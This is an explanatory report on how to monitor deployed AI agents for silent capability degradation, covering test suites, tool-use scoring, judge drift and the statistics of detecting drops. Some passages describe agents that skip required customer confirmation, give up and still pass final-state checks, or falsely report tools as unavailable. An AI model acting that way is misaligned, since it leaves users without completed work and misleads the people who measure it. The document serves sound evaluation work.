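| Falls | Steady | The product's harness, or servers that only the product uses |
| Falls | Falls | The weights or the serving stack |
| Steady | Falls | The API's servers, or a fault that the product's harness corrects |
| Steady | Steady | Nothing large enough for these tasks to detect |

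Customers who use a finished product should test that product every week, because their work depends on it. They should also test with the fixed harness, but less often, perhaps once a month, and again after an alarm or an announced update. The regular harness runs have to start before anything goes wrong, so that a run after an alarm has a baseline. A company that calls the API from its own software should treat that software as the product. A provider controls all the layers and should run both setups before every release.

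In both setups, the tester should record which model produced each reply. When Anthropic's safety filters flag requests about cybersecurity and biology, many of those requests go to other Claude models, although API customers have to switch this on. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model scored 85.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with these substitutes allowed, and 79.0% when tasks that a substitute helped to complete counted as failures. A stricter filter could therefore lower a score even if the model had lost no ability. Unless the tester works in cybersecurity or biology, it is simplest to leave out tasks from those fields.

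### Sessions, tools and stored memory

A few tasks should pause for more than an hour and then resume, to catch harness faults like Claude Code's deleted-reasoning bug. Others should run long enough for the harness to summarise the history at least twice, to catch faults like Codex's repeated compaction.

Long episodes are expensive to run, but the tester can shorten one by starting from a saved conversation and a half-finished project. Terminal-Bench (2026) proposes a similar approach, compressing the core difficulties of very long projects into smaller tasks. A saved start is also identical in every run.

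The banking tasks in τ³-bench, which builds on the benchmark by Yao and colleagues, are a useful template for tasks with long contexts and large sets of tools. The agent has to search 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens in total, and often can find the name of the tool it needs only in those documents. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. Given exactly the right documents, it still completed only 40%, so the tasks also test whether a model can apply what it has found.

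Many agents also keep a memory between sessions, which can make them perform worse over time even if nobody changes the model. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure this effect. They gave agents 50 generated sessions, totalling about 122,000 tokens, on subjects such as project decisions or a user's budget and diet. At ten points they asked about facts from earlier sessions. They kept the model's weights frozen and compared ten ways of storing and finding memories.

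It separates four kinds of decline. The agent may lose details when it shortens its notes, pick a similar but wrong entry as the memory fills up, or keep using a fact that has since changed. It may also lose facts during maintenance, such as a switch to another model.

None of the ten systems was best on all four. The simplest one stored every conversation in full and searched for relevant passages. It lost no facts, but its accuracy on facts that never changed fell by 37 points as similar entries accumulated. The drop was the same with GPT-4o-mini and the much newer GPT-6 Luna, because a better model cannot use a passage that the search fails to find. When the model wrote its own notes, switching to the newer one cut the loss of facts from 76% to 9%.

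Upgrading the model can also make an agent perform worse. In one system that repeatedly rewrites its notes, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 at session 30 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points.

Zhu and colleagues locate such a fault by repeating the questions with parts of the memory replaced. Suppose an agent answers 55% correctly on its own, 75% when given the right entries from its own memory, and 95% with the original conversations. Poor searching then accounts for 20 points of the errors, poor note-taking for another 20, and poor use of the information for the remaining 5.

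The agent was less accurate when it had to use a remembered fact in a task than when it was asked for the fact directly, so direct questions underestimated the problem. One such task was writing an email to "my gym" without being told which gym it was. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, and only a minority asked the user for the missing detail.

The study used artificial sessions and mostly small models, so the size of the decline may not carry over to a particular product. But it reveals a problem for monitoring, because an agent that keeps its memory from one weekly run to the next may get worse as the memory grows, even if the provider has changed nothing. To tell these two causes apart, a tester can save one copy of the memory and restore it before every run. If scores with the restored copy stay level while the live agent gets worse, the memory is the likely cause.

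### A specimen suite of 50 tasks

Suppose a company uses a coding agent every day and runs a customer-service agent on the same model. It could divide 50 tasks as follows:

| Tasks | What the agent has to do | What the group can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Repair a fault in one of the company's own programs, in a new session | General loss of ability, badly formed edits |
| 10 | Handle a customer's request with 40 tools, several of them easy to confuse | Wrong tools, invented order numbers |
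| 8 | Find a rule in about 200,000 tokens of documents and act on it | Faults that affect only long inputs |
| 6 | Continue a large project until the harness has summarised the history twice | Loss of information in summaries |
| 6 | Start a job, wait, and finish it (three after 70 minutes, three overnight) | Faults in resumed sessions |
| 4 | Use facts from a restored memory of 50 earlier sessions | Faults in how the agent reads its memory |
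| 4 | Complete a simple job that the model almost always gets right | Complete breakdowns |

The other choices are these:

- **Difficulty:** The model passes each of the first 46 tasks in three to seven of ten trial runs. The baseline comes from later runs.
- **Environment:** Each task has a pinned container with fixed processor and memory limits, and no access to the live internet. Simulated services and saved pages replace outside tools.
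- **Time limit:** The agent gets three times as long as its slowest successful trial run.
- **Checks:** Software tests or the final state of a database decide every result. The company replays all reference solutions before each run and saves every trajectory and output file.
- **Secrecy:** Employees write the tasks from past work and never publish them. They keep ten tested spares and avoid cybersecurity and biology.
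- **Product runs:** The company runs all 50 tasks four times a week in the real product, at different hours and on different days, because some faults appear only under heavy load.
- **Fixed-harness runs:** Every fourth week, it also runs 34 of the tasks four times each in a minimal harness. It leaves out the 16 that depend on summaries, pauses or stored memory.

This comes to 936 episodes every four weeks, or about $2,800 if an episode costs $3. By the same standards as before, comparing one week of 200 product episodes with another would reliably detect a fall from 50% to about 36%, and comparing two four-week periods would detect a fall to about 43%. Smaller groups are less sensitive because of run-to-run variance. The six resumed-session tasks provide only 24 episodes a week, enough to detect a fall from 50% to about 15%, so a company that depends heavily on resumed sessions should use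 them for more of the 50 tasks.

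## Scoring tool use

How a benchmark scores each episode determines which declines it can detect. For example, in one task from *τ-bench*, a customer called Mei Davis has received a water bottle, a pet bed and an office chair. She wants to return the bottle and exchange the other two for the cheapest versions, but the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. She will take whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle would give her $54.04 and the exchange would save her $41.64, so the agent should return the bottle.

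Suppose an agent handles this well in January. It makes five tool calls: it finds the customer, opens the order, looks up pet beds, looks up office chairs and, once Mei agrees, returns the bottle. By June the agent has got worse. It looks up pet beds twice, never asks Mei to confirm, and first tries to send the refund to a card that is not on her account. The shop's software rejects that call, and the agent repeats it with the right card. That makes seven calls, one of them a failure. Both times, the agent tells Mei the two amounts correctly. (The two runs are invented, but the task and the shop's rules are real.)

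### Matching one call to a reference

The method that takes the least compute checks a single call. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses the model's call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from its arguments, and compares it with a reference call. According to *UniACE* (2026), the name has to match exactly, including capitalization, but the order of parallel calls does not matter. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) adds that the matcher accepts a list of permitted values for some arguments, such as different date formats. This method always gives the same output the same score and doesn't require a second model.

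For Mei's order, such a test would supply the conversation up to her decision and check for a call that returns the bottle and refunds her credit card. The June agent would fail because its first call names the wrong card and the test doesn't allow a second call. This method therefore catches an error that the agent would normally correct, but it misses the repeated lookup and the skipped confirmation because both come before the call it checks.

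It can also miss a model that has become worse at using what its tools return. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) ran BFCL with functions that simply returned their own arguments, so the scores measured how well models wrote calls, not whether they could act on the results. BFCL's multi-turn tasks, however, check both a simulated state and the responses at every turn.

One part of BFCL could reward a decline in capability. It contains requests that no available tool can fulfil, and a model passes by making no call. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) points out that an unresponsive model can score well on this part. In Prejzner's experiment, the 2-bit Bielik-11B often made up an answer without calling any tool, which would have passed on these requests.

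### Checking the final state

*τ-bench* multiplies two results, each of which is 0 or 1:

episode score = (final database is correct) × (replies contain the required information)

For Mei's task, the database must show the bottle's return and no other change, and the agent's replies must contain "54.04" and "41.64". The January and June episodes both score 1. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the scoring, giving the example of an agent that can still score 1 after issuing a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

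τ²-bench offers five kinds of check, and each task uses some of them. They cover the database, conditions on the final state, the information given to the customer, statements about the conversation, and whether the expected actions took place. The telecom tasks use only conditions on the final state. An agent that began to give customers wrong information could therefore lose points in retail and none in telecom, provided that the phone ended up working.

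A final-state check can also reward an agent for doing nothing. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had three experts review 112 τ²-bench episodes and found that the benchmark had wrongly failed eight and wrongly passed three. In one of the false passes, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without attempting the returns. The episode passed because the expected final database was identical to the starting one.

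When giving up counts as a pass on tasks that require no change to the database, the score understates the effect of a fault that makes an agent give up more often. Suppose a suite has 80 tasks that require a change and 20 that require none, and the agent passes half of each group. A fault then makes it give up immediately in a fifth of all episodes. It now passes 32 of the first group instead of 40, but 12 of the second instead of 10, because it passes the 4 tasks it gives up on and half of the other 16. The score falls from 50% to 44%, but would have fallen to 40% if giving up always counted as a failure.

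Some benchmarks add checks for such gaps. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes how ToolSandbox scores intermediate milestones and forbidden events, while AppWorld tests for unintended changes. A rule that forbids any return before the customer has agreed would catch the June agent.

### Running hidden tests

The SWE-bench family scores changes to software by running tests the agent cannot see. Some tests fail before the agent starts and must pass afterwards, which shows that the agent fixed the problem. Others pass at the start and must still pass afterwards, which shows that the agent broke nothing they cover.

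For Mei's order, tests of the first kind would check that the order's status is "return requested" and that the return lists the bottle. Tests of the second kind would check that the bed and the chair are still hers and that no other order has changed. The June agent passes all of them.

Hidden tests check only what their author thought of, so if a worse agent also overwrote Mei's address, they would miss it unless one of them covered addresses. A comparison of the whole database would catch the change, but it can also fail an agent over a difference that does not matter. In 50 multi-turn BFCL tasks that Vaghasiya and colleagues inspected, 20 of the 25 failures were mismatched states. Some of these mismatches were real failures, but others came from details such as punctuation. An update that changed only how a model punctuates a note could therefore look like capability degradation.

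### Comparing the path taken

A benchmark can also compare the agent's calls with a reference path. *AuditKIT* (2026) pairs each call in the episode with at most one matching call in the reference, making as many pairs as possible, and calculates two shares:

precision = matched calls ÷ calls the agent made

recall = matched calls ÷ calls in the reference

If the January episode is the reference, the June episode has a recall of 5/5 (100%) and a precision of 5/7 (71%). The repeated lookup and the failed refund lower precision, though neither shows in the final state. Recall alone would miss both, as would the τ²-bench measure that *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) calls the action reward, because it counts only the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. None of these measures would reveal that the agent failed to ask for confirmation or told Mei the wrong amounts,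 since neither error involves a tool call.

A good agent can have low precision. It might make an extra call to reopen an order and check the return, and it can make independent lookups in any sequence. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* warns that a fixed sequence would reject an agent for skipping a redundant lookup or retrying after a temporary error. *AuditKIT* lets a tester list several valid routes and scores the agent against the one that fits best. Because it picks that route after the episode, it treats the score as an optimistic measure of agreement with the listed routes, not as independent evidence of success.

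*AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) merges several successful episodes of the same task into one branching map and uses that map as its reference. The paper applies this method to 1,136 successful attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by eight models and classifies 10.7% as "lucky passes", in which the agent retried blindly, undid its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

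An update could move a model from one end of that range to the other without changing its pass rate. The exact figure of 10.7% is less informative, because it depends on a cutoff that Sahoo and colleagues took from a related score in a pilot. For monitoring, it would be more useful to keep the references and cutoff fixed and track whether the share grows.

### Having another model judge

A language model can read a trajectory and judge whether the agent did well. Of the five methods, only this one could catch the missing confirmation without a special rule, and the judge would have to see the conversation. In *CIPO* (2026), the judge gets the task, a reference list of calls, the agent's calls with shortened results, and the agent's final answer, which would not show whether Mei had agreed. *CIPO* also counts partly completed tasks as successes, so its main score would not change if an agent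 began to finish only part of each task.

Judges also make mistakes. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited 496 episodes across four benchmarks and found that the official verdict was wrong in 18.5% of them. The error rates were 13.5% and 30.5% for the two benchmarks scored by a judge, and 9.8% and 20.0% for the two scored mainly by fixed rules.

Scoring errors make a decline harder to detect even when they occur at a constant rate. If a check wrongly passes a share f of failed episodes and wrongly fails a share g of successful ones, a true success rate p produces a score of p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f. A change in p changes the score by only 1 − f − g times as much. With f and g both at 10%, a ten-point drop in the success rate appears as an eight-point drop in the score, and a tester needs about 50% more episodes to detect it than with an error-free check.

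Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the 95 tasks of LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same model and got scores between 57.9% and 76.8%. In each run, a judge model wrote new criteria for every task and then applied them. The 19-point range can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the agent's attempts also varied. The standard deviation was 5.4 points, and chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points on 95 pass-or-fail tasks. To isolate the judge's share, they would have had to score the same saved trajectories repeatedly.

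A judge is safest when its role is narrow. In Microsoft's hotel-booking example, code checks that the booking includes the customer's request for a quiet room, and the judge decides only whether the agent said that the room was subject to availability. Vaghasiya and colleagues' benchmark also limits the judge, which cannot overrule a failed state check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 401 of 420 episodes, and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. Agreement may be lower on other tasks, since the researchers chose these themselves.

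For Mei's task, code should check the return and the two amounts, and the judge should decide only whether the customer agreed before the agent returned the bottle.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A monitor that uses a judge compares the judge's verdicts in June with its verdicts in January. If the judge has become stricter, the score falls even though the agent has not changed, while a judge that has become more lenient can hide a real decline.

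Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested how upgrading a judge model changes its scores by giving old and new versions of three open-weight judges the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. It could still tell good code from bad. Testers therefore need to try a new judge on the kind of material it will score. Zhang and Yang suggest an audit of about 200 calls before switching.

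The simplest precaution is to download an open-weight judge and keep using that copy with the same prompt and settings. A version-pinned judge from an API is less safe because it is also a deployed model and can change without notice.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) offers a way to detect such changes. Before monitoring starts, people label a fixed set of items, and the current judge rescores some of them at regular intervals. The items and the human labels never change, so a growing gap between judge and labels has to come from the judge. In tests on chatbot replies, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, and the method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs. But if the product and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only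 to the judge.

When the provider retires a judge model, the tester can have its replacement score the saved baseline trajectories and use those scores as the new baseline, without rerunning any agent.

The model that plays the customer needs the same care. If it started to leave out that Mei wants both amounts, the agent would look worse. The τ²-bench paper reports that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the older retail tasks and 16% in the new telecom tasks. The rates for critical errors were 12% and 6%. A new version of the customer model could change these rates and move the score by several points.

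### Success over several attempts

Testers often run each task several times and report one of two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with c successes in n attempts, Yao and colleagues give these unbiased estimates, which the tester then averages over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

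pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If the agent handles Mei's request correctly in six of eight attempts, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes. Pass^4 is therefore 15/70, or 21%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include at least one success. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average.

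A decline looks much larger in pass^k. If every task has the same success rate and it falls five points, from 90% to 85%, pass^4 falls about 13 points, from 65.6% (0.9⁴) to 52.2% (0.85⁴). Pass@4 falls only from 99.99% to 99.95%.

As with errors that compound over many steps, the random error grows along with the drop, so the larger drop in pass^4 is not stronger evidence of a decline. Suppose a tester runs 100 such tasks four times each, before and after the change. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is 2.3 points for single-run success and 6.9 points for pass^4. The observed drop is 2.1 standard errors for single-run success and 1.9 for pass^4, so if anything, pass^4 makes the decline slightly harder to establish.

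Pass^k adds information when tasks differ in difficulty. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-5.4 passed 65% of single attempts at 507 business tasks. If every task had been equally hard, it would almost never have passed a task 20 times in a row, but it did so on 25% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K2.6 both passed about 38% of single attempts, yet Opus passed all 20 attempts on 14% of the tasks and Kimi on only 3%.

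An update could turn one such profile into the other while single-run success stays flat. That would be a behaviour change rather than degradation, but a company whose customers expect the same request to work every time would still want to know about it. The company should report pass^k next to single-run success and not count the two as separate signs of decline.

### Process measures to log

The June agent passes every outcome check above except the single-call match, but its log shows that something has changed. These measures cost almost nothing to record:

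| Measure | How it can change while the outcome score stays flat |
|---|---|
| Failed calls, by type (unknown tool, invalid argument, missing record, tool unavailable) | The agent makes more mistakes but corrects them, as with Mei's card |
| Retries | More tasks succeed only on a second try |
| Steps | The agent looks up the same product twice |
| Tokens | The agent reasons for longer before each call, so the same result costs more |
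| Time | The servers slow down, but the agent still finishes within the limit |
| Early stops, by cause (agent gave up, step or time limit, error budget, crash) | The agent gives up on tasks it would have failed anyway, or on tasks where doing nothing passes |

Testers should record both the time to the first token and the total time, because a busy server and a longer answer affect them differently. Vaghasiya and colleagues also record success at the first attempt separately from success after a repair. A tester who records the failed calls in each successful episode can calculate the success-under-K curve that revealed the damage to the 4-bit Gemma.

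Sorting failed episodes by cause also helps. Microsoft assigned each failure a main cause. On average across models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup in 77.5% of failures, made the wrong change in 12.1%, gave a faulty reply in 7.9%, and never attempted the change in 2.5%. If an update led the agent to make wrong changes where it had previously made none, the score would stay the same, but customers would have more to undo.

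Process measures can mislead if the tester uses the wrong denominator or compares different tasks. An agent that gives up after its first error makes few failed calls per episode, so it can look more accurate than one that keeps trying. The average number of steps in successful episodes can fall because the agent now fails the long tasks. The tester should report both the share of calls that fail and the number of failed calls per episode, and compare step counts on the same tasks.

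A change in one of these measures is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove degradation. For example, the drop in token use after OpenAI improved Codex's editing tool was a gain.

### How scoring rules reversed a comparison

The rules for choosing episodes and reading answers can determine which of two models looks better. Hu showed this with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which worked on 20 order-management tasks under five prompts. In a typical task, the agent looked up an order, the customer and a discount, then calculated the amount due.

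Hu first ran each version on all 20 tasks with working tools. On the tasks it passed, Hu then made one necessary tool call fail but let an identical second call work, and repeated this for every call on the required path. One could reasonably score each version on the tasks it passed at first, score both versions on the tasks that both had passed, or score both on all 20 and count a task as failed if the version could not do it even with working tools.

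The table gives the 8-bit version's success rate minus the 4-bit version's, in percentage points, so a positive number means the 8-bit version succeeded more often. The number of shared tasks is in brackets.

| Model and prompt | Each version's own tasks | Shared tasks | All 20 tasks | All 20, strict parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt 0 | +14.4 | +20.2 (14) | +27.5 | +12.5 |
| Llama, prompt 1 | +0.6 | +3.9 (17) | +5.0 | +10.0 |
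| Llama, prompt 2 | −0.7 | +4.4 (15) | +6.7 | 0 |
| Llama, prompt 3 | +4.2 | +4.2 (20) | +4.2 | 0 |
| **Llama, prompt 4** | **−17.5** | **0 (9)** | **+28.3** | **−15.0** |
| Qwen, prompt 0 | +17.0 | +8.3 (4) | +33.3 | +31.7 |
| Qwen, prompt 1 | −3.3 | −3.3 (10) | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Qwen, prompt 2 | −7.6 | −10.0 (10) | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| Qwen, prompt 3 | −47.6 | −50.0 (10) | −28.3 | −28.3 |
| Qwen, prompt 4 | +35.0 | +35.0 (10) | +17.5 | +17.5 |

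The episodes in the bold row support three different conclusions, depending on which tasks are counted. With working tools, the 8-bit Llama passed 19 tasks and the 4-bit version passed 10. When each was scored on the tasks it had passed, the 4-bit version recovered from every failure and the 8-bit version recovered 82.5% of the time. That gives the 4-bit version a 17.5-point advantage, but the 8-bit version was scored on nearly twice as many tasks. On the nine tasks that both had passed, they did equally well. Over all 20 tasks, the 4-bit version succeeded 50% of the time and the 8-bit version about 78%.

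For the last column, Hu rescored the same logs under stricter rules. The prompts told the agent to submit the amount as a plain number, but Hu's harness also accepted an expression such as "200.0 * 0.5" and evaluated it. Under prompt 4, the 8-bit Llama relied on this in 30 of its 38 successful episodes and the 4-bit version in 3 of 20. When Hu rejected such answers, along with any turn that was not strictly valid JSON, the 8-bit version went from 28.3 points ahead to 15 points behind. Which version is better therefore depends on whether the software that receives the answers can evaluate such expressions.

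The prompt mattered just as much. Qwen's results under prompts 3 and 4 were still opposite when Hu compared the same ten tasks and when the parser was strict. The prompts differed in more than wording, since only prompt 0 included an instruction to try repeatedly before declaring a tool unavailable. In a further test, a 3-bit Llama recovered from none of 32 failures under prompt 1. In 31 of them, it stopped and reported the tool as unavailable when one retry would have worked. Under prompt 0, it recovered 78% of the time on nine tasks that it had passed under every prompt.

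The experiment is too small to show how common such reversals are, since it tests two small models on 20 tasks built from two similar templates. The 95% interval for the 28.3-point advantage runs from 6.7 to 48.3 points. The model might also have corrected its answers if the harness had rejected them at the time. But the reversals in the bold row follow directly from differences between the scoring rules, which would remain with a larger sample.

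A monitor therefore has to score the same tasks every time. The score should cover every task the tester scheduled, with missing results listed separately. According to the software notes for *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, one option silently skips any task without a result, so the score could rise if requests for the hardest tasks timed out. The overall summary counts every category the tester did not run as zero, which can lower the overall score.

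The parser also has to stay the same between runs, and it should be as strict as the software that uses the agent's output in practice. If the tester has to change the parser, they can rescore the saved logs, as with a corrected check. The task's wording and the tester's own instructions should also stay the same between runs, and they should match what real users or the company's software send.

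When running the real product, however, the tester should keep the provider's changes to its system prompt or parser, because the monitor is meant to detect their effects.

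## Telling a real drop from noise

An agent's score changes from run to run even when the tasks and scoring rules stay the same. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares this to flaky software tests, which can pass and then fail on an unchanged program. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) measured the variation over 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable token.

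A tester who sees a score fall by four points has to work out how often chance alone would produce such a fall. The answer depends heavily on the method, and the public tracker run by MarginLab, a company with no ties to the model providers, is a good example.

### The alert of January 2026

MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and compares the pass rates for the past day, week and month with a baseline. It started the tracker in response to Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem. FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always using the latest release of Claude Code, so the tracker's results also reflect changes to the harness.

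In late January 2026, the tracker was testing Opus 4.5 against a baseline of 58%. It reported 50% for one day and 54% across the past month's 655 runs. It called the monthly drop statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The alert started a long discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, which frontpage reproduces.

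The daily score was weak evidence, since the tracker's threshold for one day was 14 points. The monthly drop is significant at the 5% level if z, the drop divided by its standard error, exceeds 1.96. If the true pass rate was still 58%, the standard error for 655 runs is √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 655), or 1.93 points. The 4-point drop then gives a z of 4 ÷ 1.93 = 2.1, which is significant.

But this calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact, although it also came from a limited number of runs. A commenter on Hacker News objected that the tracker seemed to count the uncertainty in only one of the two scores, and thresholds that MarginLab later published for Opus 4.6 support this. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that a change had to exceed 13.8 points over 50 runs, 4.8 over 350 or 2.3 over 1,400. At a pass rate of 54%, the simple formula with an exact baseline gives 13.8, 5.2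 and 2.6 points. The published thresholds are no higher than these, so they make no allowance for error in the baseline.

If the January baseline also used 655 runs, the standard error of the difference is 2.74 points and z is 1.5. A difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in seven.

For z to reach 1.96, the baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or four months at 50 runs a day. Opus 4.5 had been out for only about two months. Even if MarginLab had run its 50 tasks every day since the release and used all those runs as the baseline, z would have been about 1.9. Commenters noticed that the graph began later, on 8 January. By this calculation, the alert was premature unless MarginLab had collected its baseline much faster than its daily results.

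A member of the Claude Code team confirmed in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a problem in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. He later added that the company had written new evaluations to catch it.

The fault is unlikely to explain the whole four-point drop in the monthly score. Over 655 runs, that drop amounts to 26 extra failures. The fault affected at most three daily tests, or 150 runs, so to cause all of them it would have had to lower the pass rate on those days by about 17 points, to roughly 40%. If it had lowered the pass rate on those days by eight points, the monthly score would have fallen by only 1.8 points. The rest of the drop would need another explanation, which could be chance.

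### How many runs a four-point drop takes

The standard formula for the number of runs needed in each of two periods is:

runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates before and after the change. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting both apparent rises and apparent drops, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%. For a fall from 58% to 54%, the formula gives about 2,400 runs before the change and 2,400 after.

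MarginLab estimated that its 50 daily runs would cost $100 to $150 at API prices, or $2 to $3 each.

| Fall from 58% to | Runs needed each time | Days at 50 runs a day | API cost each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 9,600 | 192 | $19,000 to $29,000 |
| 54% | 2,400 | 48 | $4,800 to $7,200 |
| 50% | 600 | 12 | $1,200 to $1,800 |
| 43% | 170 | 4 | $340 to $510 |

MarginLab avoids most of this cost by using a $200-a-month subscription. In the discussion, a SWE-bench co-creator recommended that MarginLab run 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would collect 2,400 runs in under two days but cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day at API prices.

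A tracker can reliably detect only drops larger than its alert threshold. If the true drop equals the threshold, the measured drop will exceed it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of an alert, the true drop has to be about 1.4 times the threshold. With MarginLab's published thresholds, the drop must be about 20 points to be detected in a day, 7 in a week, or 3 in a month, and larger if the baseline is uncertain.

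With 655 runs in each period, a real fall from 58% to 54% would trigger an alert less than a third of the time. Any measured drop that did trigger an alert would overstate the real fall, because it would have to exceed 5.4 points to count as significant.

### Running the same tasks every time

The calculations so far assume that the model is equally likely to pass every task. But some tasks are much easier than others, and MarginLab appears to use the same 50 every day. When the tasks are fixed, the number of passes varies only because the model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. If the model passes task i with probability pᵢ, the variance of the number of passes in one run through the set is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all the tasks.

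Suppose the model passes 25 of the 50 tasks 90% of the time, 5 of them half the time and 20 of them 20% of the time. Its average is 58%. The variance in the number of tasks passed is 25 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.16 = 6.7, so the standard deviation of the daily score is √6.7 ÷ 50, or 5.2 points. The simple formula, √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 50), uses only the average and gives 7.0 points. This is too high because it includes the variation from choosing tasks at random, and the tasks are the same every day.

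If MarginLab's tasks had this mix of difficulties and the baseline rested on 655 runs, z for January would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5, which is borderline significant. The commenter was right that the tracker ignored the uncertainty in its baseline, but the tracker's formula probably also overstated the noise in both scores, which partly offsets the first error. MarginLab could settle the question with its results for each task, but the published totals are not enough.

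A task that can never pass adds neither noise nor information to the score. If 15 of the 50 tasks could not be solved, in line with OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro as a whole, a score of 58% would mean 29 passes out of a possible 35. MarginLab selected its tasks from the full benchmark, so it may have avoided some of the unsolvable ones.

Very easy and very hard tasks do make the score steadier, but that is no reason to prefer them to tasks of middling difficulty.

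### Comparing each task with itself

In April 2026, the company BridgeMind AI claimed that Anthropic had secretly degraded Claude Opus 4.6. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that BridgeMind had compared a score of 83.3% on 6 tasks with a later score of 68.3% on 30. On the tasks that both tests included, the results had barely changed.

A paired comparison, which compares each task's result before an update with its result after, can make a real drop easier to detect. Suppose a tester runs 300 tasks once before an update and once after, and the number of passes falls from 174 (58%) to 159 (53%). If the tester treats the two runs as unrelated samples, z is 1.2. But suppose 40 tasks changed from pass to fail and 25 from fail to pass. If the update had no effect, each of these 65 tasks was equally likely to change in either direction, so z is (40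 − 25) ÷ √65 = 1.9. This is much stronger evidence of a drop, though still just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

With several runs per task, the tester subtracts each task's earlier pass rate from its later one and averages the results. This removes the variation in difficulty between tasks, which the formula for fixed tasks also removes, so the tester should count that benefit only once.

Both methods show whether the model has got worse at these particular tasks. To find out whether it has got worse at similar work in general, the tester has to allow for the choice of tasks, usually by resampling:

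1. Draw 50 tasks at random from the 50 in the set, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the earlier and later runs of each task together, and calculate the average change in pass rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A drop can be real on the tasks tested without showing that the model is generally worse. Suppose the model always passed two of the 50 tasks before an update and now always fails them, while its pass rate on the other 48 stays the same. The score has fallen by four points. If the tester has run each task 20 times, the fall on those two tasks is beyond doubt. But if the tester resamples the 50 tasks with replacement, about 13% of the resampled sets contain neither of the two and show no drop, so the 95% range includes zero. The tester can conclude that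 something has broken, but not that the model is generally worse at programming. A good next step is to replay the two tasks' reference solutions, in case the tasks are at fault.

Resampling the individual runs instead of the tasks would be a mistake. Thirteen runs of each of 50 tasks give 650 results, but only 50 tasks' worth of evidence about programming in general.

### Looking every day

A 5% chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If a tracker checks for a drop every day, each check has a 2.5% chance of reporting one when nothing has changed (the other 2.5% is the chance of reporting a false improvement). Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false drop is 1 − 0.975³⁰, or 53%. Weekly and monthly checks raise that chance further, as does tracking several products.

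The simplest correction divides the 5% false-alarm rate by the number of checks. For 30 daily checks, this raises the threshold for flagging a drop from about 14 points to 22, so a daily test of 50 runs can detect little except a severe drop. The correction is too strict for a 30-day average recalculated daily, because each day's average shares 29 of its 30 days with the previous one. A tester who needs only a monthly answer can avoid the problem by testing the average on one set date each month and ignoring the averages in between.

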